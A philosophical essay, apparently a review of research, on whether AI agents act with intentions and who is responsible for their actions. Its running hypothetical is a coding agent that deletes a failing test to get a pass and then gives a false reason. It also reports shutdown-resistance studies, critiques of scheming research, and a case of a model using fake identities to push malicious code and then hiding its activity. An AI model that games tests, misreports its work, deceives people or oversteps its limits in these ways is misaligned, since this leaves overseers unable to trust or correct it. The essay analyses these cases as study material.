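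Research by Eric Todd and colleagues offers one candidate. Given the prompt "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will continue with "down". The researchers found a pattern of activity that seems to represent the task of finding opposites. When they inserted this pattern into a model that was reading only the word "common", the model produced "rare".

The other candidate comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of the word "rabbit" was already active before Claude wrote any of the second line. It made Claude more likely to end the line with "rabbit" and influenced the words before it so that they led up to that ending.

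This is good evidence of planning, at least over a few words. The representation also seems to direct what the model does, though Williams sees two complications. First, directing might not be its function. A model that has learned only to predict other people's text might have states that steer its own writing as a side effect, much as a heart makes a noise although its function is to pump blood. Second, the same states can be active while the model is reading a prompt, before it is writing anything for them to direct.

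Williams finds that the model's processing resembles intention least in commitment. A woman may want to go to both Denmark and Thailand, but once she intends to spend her holiday in Denmark, she has ruled out spending the same holiday in Thailand. While "rabbit" was active in the model, other possible endings, including "habit", were active too, and all of them had some influence on the line. The model then picks each word partly at random, so it might have ended the line differently on another run.

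A stalking cat may have nearly the opposite profile, since it seems to settle on one bird but perhaps never plans more than a few minutes ahead. Williams concludes that models have states that resemble intentions in some respects but not others, and that there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether these are intentions.

For an agent that works over many steps, its written reasoning may supply some of the missing commitment. Suppose the coding agent writes that it will fix the bug and then rerun the tests. It may have chosen these words partly at random, but it now reads this one plan whenever it decides what to do next. Hao and colleagues found that such text can have a strong influence: one inserted sentence removed the expected item from more than 90% of Qwen3-235B's lists. A written plan isn't always enough, since DeepSeek-R1 quite often ignored the inserted sentence, but people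 also abandon their plans.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have unified beliefs or intentions, and recommends using such words only for carefully specified functional roles. Williams's list of features is an attempt to specify such a role. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a stricter version of his method, on which an inner state counts as an intention only if it fits the list for intentions and doesn't also fit the list for beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* looks at both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. That seems wise, since a plan to write "rabbit" is little evidence about whether an agent would stick to a plan that takes all day.

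### Signing apes and scheming models

Researchers who read goals into what models write may be repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach apes language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares those attempts with recent research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want.

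A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded all of Nim's exchanges and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest utterances had no grammar. One of them was 16 signs that just asked for an orange repeatedly.

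Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming also relies too much on striking anecdotes. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, but a researcher had actually suggested the website and done the browsing.

Summerfield and colleagues also complain that many studies lack controls. One study reported that models cheated at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. In other studies, researchers told a model to pursue a goal at all costs and also to shut down, and reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless comparison, in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better. If the model wavered in the same way, conflicting instructions could explain the resistance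 without any scheming.

Their criticism also applies to the hint experiments. They ask how often we should expect a model to leave out a hint by chance, given that researchers disagree about how written reasoning relates to what happens inside the model.

Later experiments meet some of these criticisms. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on opposite claims about what its grader wanted, so each copy served as a control for the other. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which shares an author with *Lessons from a Chimp*, accepts that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. It compares an agent's moves through a grid with the best possible moves and examines the agent's internal representations. Millière and Buckner likewise recommend combining controlled tests of behaviour with experiments that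 change a model's internal states. Terrace could run only the behavioural tests with Nim.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anybody, and we can't tell from his performance how he will behave at home. This is a good reason not to predict an agent's ordinary behaviour from one elaborate story. But an actor has aims apart from his character's. If a model has none, we can't contrast the character's intentions with the model's. An agent that deletes a company's files while playing a part also does real harm, whereas the actor only pretends to.

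Terrace thought Nim had learned that making lots of signs got him what he wanted. If so, Nim wasn't making sentences, but Terrace's explanation suggests that he was signing in order to get an orange. Similarly, a model that seemed to be scheming but was only following instructions may still have been trying to do what it was told.

### What a false reason leaves open

The company can test its agent's explanation similarly, by running the agent again with a failing test that is plainly up to date. If the agent still deletes the test and calls it out of date, we have good grounds for thinking that this wasn't the reason it acted on. If it fixes the bug instead, the explanation is more plausible, though the company would want to vary other things before accepting it.

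The agent may have deleted the test on purpose even if its explanation is false, just as self-deceived people still act on purpose. Even *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that a speaker can have an implicit intention without being able to put it into words. The experiments with hints and inserted reasons therefore count against trusting the reasons models give, but they don't show that models have no intentions.

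A true explanation wouldn't show that an agent acted intentionally either. We could connect a thermostat to a loudspeaker that announces, whenever the heating comes on, "I turned it on because the room was below 20 degrees." The announcement would be correct every time and would depend on the same state that switched on the heating. Few people would conclude that the thermostat had acted intentionally.

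## Can an account without a definition guide judgements about AI agents?

A company whose coding agent has deleted a failing test needs an account of intentional action that helps it judge whether the agent has intentions and, if so, which ones. An agent that deleted the test to get a passing result needs different handling from one that deleted it to weaken the checks. The company would also like to predict what the agent will do on the next project, and it needs to determine who is responsible if the missing test harms a customer.

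Ward and colleagues' formula works fairly well for the second task, but it assumes that the system has beliefs and preferences and that its outputs are its decisions. An account without a definition would therefore be most useful if it could help with the first task.

### Non-reductive accounts and a new case

Primitivists treat intentional action as basic and set no conditions for it, so their view gives the company no way to decide whether its agent acts intentionally. A primitivist can reply that people often judge new cases well without a definition. For example, a child who has learned what red is from tomatoes and fire engines can tell whether an unfamiliar fruit is red. But that works because people who look at the fruit mostly agree on its colour, and people don't agree on whether AI agents act intentionally.

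The signs that infants respond to don't help much either, since a coding agent has no body and its fluent text is weak evidence that it acts intentionally. The company can still run experiments on its agent, and a primitivist can accept the results as evidence. But a causal theorist could use the same results, so primitivism adds nothing to them.

Michael Thompson's account gives more guidance, because an AI agent usually leaves a log in which we can look for the structure of means and ends that he describes. If the agent opened a file to delete the test, and deleted the test to get a pass, we can answer "Why?" and "How?" at each step. The company can then tell which intentions the agent had, if it had any. But on this account an action also depends on the agent's own idea of what it is doing, and the company doesn't know whether its agent has such an idea.

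Knowledge of the species can help with animals, but an AI agent has no species, so we would have to use something else. Deleting the test is a malfunction if we go by what the agent's designers wanted, but if we go by what its training rewarded, deleting tests may be just what agents of this kind do.

Accounts of intentional action based on human practice apply too easily to AI agents. People already ask why an AI agent did something, and they answer on its behalf, as they do for a cat. But people talk this way about almost anything that moves. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, recalls a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people were willing to treat moving geometric shapes as agents. One of the main ways we correct such talk is to ask the agent why it acted, but AI agents often give reasons they didn't act on.

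Kelley's shortcut of attending first to what people do on purpose may not suit AI agents, because we may not be able to tell at a glance what they are doing on purpose, and they may not consciously control anything. A company that has to check thousands of its agent's actions may do better to start with those that have the largest effects, intended or not.

### A profile of abilities

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes a system's agency by where the system falls on five scales, so perhaps the company shouldn't look for a single verdict.

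The first is goal-directedness. A system has a minimal degree of it if it keeps seeking certain states in many situations, so that crediting it with goals helps us predict or understand it. All living things and chess programs have this much. A higher degree requires choosing actions by their outcomes and the value of those outcomes, which outcome devaluation tests for. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without being prompted, and to rely more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without going through anyone else. Planning requires having learned that a step can be worth taking for what it makes possible later. Intentionality, in Dung's sense, is acting for reasons.

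The table applies these scales to three systems. The last column extends Dung's remarks to the coding agent.

| Scale | Cat | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At least minimal | Minimal | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | High | Waits for a prompt | Needs a task, then works alone |
| Efficacy | High | Only produces text | Changes files itself |
| Planning | At least minimal | Little over long periods | Plans over many steps |
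| Intentionality | Perhaps | Open | Open |

Even people can score high on some scales and low on others. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on everything else. Dung therefore counts one system as having more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one, which leaves some pairs of systems unranked.

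This is a good way to compare what systems can do, and most of it can be tested by experiment. But the company's first question falls under the last scale. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. Dung offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without such reflection. If reflection is necessary, the cat would get no score on that scale. Otherwise, we need to know what else would be enough, which we can't learn from the profile.

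A profile also describes lasting abilities, but the company wants to know what its agent was trying to do on one occasion. Similarly, we can't use a chess player's rating to work out why she moved her bishop.

### The best explanation

*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) suggests asking whether we explain a system best by treating it as an intentional agent. The idea comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. We take what he called the "intentional stance" towards a system when we assume it has beliefs and desires and predict that it will act rationally on them. Dennett held that if such predictions are reliable for a wide range of behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

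List is more cautious and treats a good explanation of this kind as evidence of intentional agency. A driving licence is likewise evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to drive. So List can use the test without defining intentional agency by it.

For free will, List also requires that the system have alternatives and control what it does. Control means that the system's aims and beliefs make the difference to its behaviour. Suppose I raise my arm to vote "yes". I wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote that way, and I would have raised it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. A computer or a brain can have this control even though it can also be described in terms of tiny physical events. Someone who wants to know why I raised my arm learns more from my intention than from the exact state of my neurons.

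List denies that a thermostat or a chess computer qualifies, because we can explain both at least as well without mentioning choices. A chess computer follows a rule that takes it from each position to the next. But Dennett used chess computers as an example of systems that call for the intentional stance, and Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, agrees that an opponent has no other way to predict their moves. List is right that the rule exists, but nobody playing against the computer can work it out move by move. So whether the intentional explanation is the best one seems to depend on who is explaining and what they can calculate.

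List allows that a system may count as an agent if it is so complex that explaining its behaviour any other way is practically infeasible. An AI system might then stop counting as an agent once we had better tools for reading its internal workings, even though the system itself had not changed. List can reply that we would still explain how people vote by their preferences even if we could follow every neuron, because their preferences are what make the difference to how they vote. If a system's preferences make the difference to what it does, that is a better reason to treat it as an agent than its complexity is.

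Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different difficulty in a comment on jbkjr's post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). People who worry about advanced AI expect it to do something it has never done before, perhaps something that leads to human extinction, and they typically explain this by saying that it will pursue the wrong goal. But if "it pursues a goal" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, all the evidence for that reliability comes from situations in which nobody died. It is then unclear why the stance should still be reliable when it predicts that everyone will die.

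The CoinRun agent is a small example, since researchers could no longer predict its behaviour by assuming it wanted the coin once they had moved the coin. Shah concluded that arguments about AI risk need something more, such as facts about how a system works inside or the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

jbkjr replied that we can demand an intentional explanation that also holds in new situations. To find one, we would have to match the actual causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, and for that we need the facts Shah mentions. But these facts add to the intentional stance and don't replace it, since it still tells us what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed with this.

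The company has the same problem on a smaller scale if a desire to pass and a desire for the grader's approval would each explain everything its agent has done so far.

### Arguments that language models have no intentions

List's test could be misguided if language models are not the kind of thing that can have intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that only agents who can undertake commitments are morally responsible. To undertake a commitment, an agent must be able to take its actions as its own and must have what Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, meaning that its thoughts are about something *for the agent*. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.

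Keshet groups language models with the thermometer, arguing that they learn statistical relations between words and have no access to what the words stand for. They usually pick each word partly at random, and Keshet points out that randomness isn't choice. On this view, models that write out their reasoning first are only producing more text in the same way.

Keshet is right about randomness, but this shows only that we shouldn't look for choice in the random selection of words. A model can also run without randomness, always taking the most likely word. If models choose anything, they do so in the processing that makes some words more likely than others. Keshet's argument that they don't choose there relies heavily on a description of what models learn to do in training, and Millière and Buckner have warned that such a description may not cover everything a trained model does.

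A cat stalks on purpose, though it can't answer for its stalking, endorse it or disown it, and nobody holds it morally responsible. So intentional action doesn't require taking one's actions as one's own in Keshet's sense, even if moral responsibility does.

The cat presumably does have intrinsic intentionality, in that the bird means something to it. Keshet could therefore deny that AI agents act intentionally without denying that cats do. But we would need a way to tell which systems have intrinsic intentionality, and Keshet thinks the right functional organisation isn't enough. Contact with the world might help. A coding agent has a little, since it runs the tests and sees the results, but Keshet could call those results just more text. It is hard to say how much contact would be enough, or what experiment would show it.

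*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) gives a clearer test, drawn from living things. An agent must produce, or at least sustain, itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must have norms that come from its own need to keep existing. It must also initiate its interactions with the world, not merely react. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food, and it moves itself to where the sugar is.

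A language model fails the first two, they argue, because people and machines maintain it and its training goals come from outside. On the third, they say that a bare model only responds to prompts, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They concede that when engineers add memory, planning and tools, the system becomes more of a source of what it does, but they still don't consider it a genuine agent.

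They also say that models don't realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them. But a coding agent can run the tests, find a failure and try something else without waiting for a prompt. They can reply that the standard it applies still came from outside. A clerk who files invoices because her employer told her to also applies a standard that came from outside, yet she files them on purpose.

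They can answer this because they think a person's goals belong to a network of habits and plans that she keeps going by acting. On that view, the clerk has made the filing part of her own life. The account could also apply to AI in principle, since a machine with no metabolism might sustain a network of habits. But the clerk's intention doesn't seem to depend on this network. If she stopped caring this afternoon about the life her job belongs to, she would still be filing on purpose until she left the office. The bacterium also meets the account's conditions, though few people would say that it swims on purpose. The account separates living things from machines better than it separates intentional action from everything else.

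### One desire or several?

Frankish is as generous to language models as he can be, but his conclusion is still close to the sceptics'. Following Dennett, he credits a chatbot with any belief that helps to predict its answers. He asked ChatGPT about the wedding of the French novelist Balzac. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, that he was therefore not in Rome that day, and that a reader who wanted to visit the place should go to Berdychiv. To predict these answers, we have to assume that the chatbot believes Balzac was married there.

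Desires are harder to find, because a chatbot has no needs that it could meet by informing or warning anyone. Frankish concludes that it has just one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player must give replies that are cooperative by human standards. So it performs only one type of intentional action, making moves in the game. It doesn't give advice or make promises, even when it produces the words people use to do so.

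A chess computer has no needs either, though, and Frankish credits it with a desire to play chess, so a lack of needs can't be what rules out other desires. He limits the list with the rule that we should credit a system only with the desires we need to predict it. He accepts that if we had only people's words to go on, we might read them as playing the chat game too. We credit people with more because their words fit in with the rest of what they do.

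A coding agent also does more than talk. We would expect it to delete a test if it wanted a pass, but not if it just wanted to give cooperative replies. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a case reported by the UK's AI Security Institute. During cyber-security testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. These steps make sense together if the model was trying to get the code approved. Fourie treats the incident as anecdotal evidence, and we would want to see what the model did when its task was different.

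Frankish could say that such systems are playing a coding game or a hacking game. But if an agent scores in the coding game by passing the tests, even a desire to score is something the company needs to know about.

Wong thinks the disagreement between generous and sceptical views reflects two ways of investigating agency. The first is to start with systems we already accept as agents, find out what they have inside, and look for the same thing elsewhere. Wong includes accounts based on life here, along with Anscombe's question "Why?", because that question requires the power of reason. This approach risks excluding agents that are built differently. The second is to look only at behaviour, as Dennett does, which risks finding agents everywhere.

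Wong thinks we need evidence about both a system's behaviour and its internal workings. If a system behaved just like an agent and we then found nothing inside it that could support agency, we would take back our judgement, as a customer might on learning that the helpful voice on the telephone was a set of recordings. The experiments on what models believe about their graders and those on how Claude plans a rhyme together provide the sort of combined evidence Wong has in mind.

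Wong also attributes many researchers' doubts that ChatGPT was an agent partly to its weak results on tests of abstract reasoning, such as visual logic puzzles. This reason is now much weaker, because Wong's evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and by 2025 Barandiaran and Almendros had reported that leading models matched or beat people on many reasoning tests. Poor results were never strong evidence about intentional action, because a cat acts intentionally but would do far worse on the puzzles.

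### Who answers for what an agent does?

Courts have to decide cases before this debate is settled. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that they can, because courts have long used intent to allocate responsibility without claiming to look into anyone's mind. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he was serious. Corporations can also be guilty of crimes, although they have no minds.

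They propose that courts weigh five factors in deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

- How far did the system choose its own means, without a person directing it at the time?
- Did it keep pursuing its objective when it met obstacles?
- Did its design lead people to rely on it?
- Is its behaviour too opaque for anyone to reconstruct?
- Was it working somewhere risky, such as in health care or with children?

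Their experiments are relevant to the first two. Over 50 trials in which one thing after another went wrong, the agents never drifted from their objective, though they sometimes gave up. Under extreme constraints, some switched to another programming language, although nothing in their instructions had suggested it.

Gervais and Nay think a court should be free to find enough to support a claim of negligent design but not a criminal charge. In either case, responsibility falls on the people who developed the system, deployed it, built it into other products or used it. The law already treats animals similarly. If a dog known to be dangerous bites someone, its keeper is liable, and the court doesn't have to decide what the dog intended.

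Fourie doubts that this will always be enough. If a system adopts a subgoal that nobody gave it, we may be unable to trace its actions back to any particular person. Fourie therefore wants to allow for the possibility that AI systems are agents in law without being moral agents. Gervais and Nay object that holding the system itself responsible would let people shift blame onto something that no court can meaningfully punish. Their view seems safer as long as there is a company that can pay.

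Keshet also says that responsibility stays with people, but for a different reason, which is that language models can't bear it. List, who is much more willing to see AI systems as agents, says that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought, which animals arguably lack. So we can often decide who is responsible for what an AI agent does before we know whether it has intentions.

### Two verdicts on the deleted test

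Suppose that the company applies List's test to its coding agent. When the company locks the test file, the agent switches off the program that runs the tests. When the company makes the bug easy to fix, the agent fixes it. When the company says that nobody needs a pass, the agent leaves the file alone. The hypothesis that the agent wants a pass and takes the easiest route explains all three results, while an account of the individual computations would need a separate explanation for each. The company would then have good evidence that the agent deleted the test to get a pass, but none that it wanted to weaken the checks.

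Now suppose that the software runs in a hospital, and a patient is harmed by a fault that the missing test would have caught. Gervais and Nay's factors strongly support treating the agent's conduct as intentional. The agent chose its own means and kept going until it got a pass, the hospital relied on the result, and the setting was dangerous. But the factors apply to the agent's conduct as a whole, so unlike List's test, they don't distinguish between getting a pass and weakening the checks.

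If the same agent deletes the same test from an unreleased video game, List's verdict doesn't change, because the agent's aims explain its behaviour just as well. The legal case becomes weaker, because the setting is harmless and nobody outside the company has relied on the result.

The two accounts can also differ over the accident in which a fault garbles the agent's command and the garbled command happens to delete the test. List requires that the agent would have done the same thing in similar circumstances with the same aim, but doesn't say which circumstances count as similar. If they include cases in which the fault garbles the command differently, the agent usually wouldn't have deleted the test, so the deletion wasn't under its control. If they include only cases without the fault, the agent would have deleted the test anyway, so the accident counts as something it did on purpose.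 The choice matters much less on Gervais and Nay's account, because the hospital relied on the software just as much and the setting was just as dangerous. A court might well hold the company responsible for both deletions.
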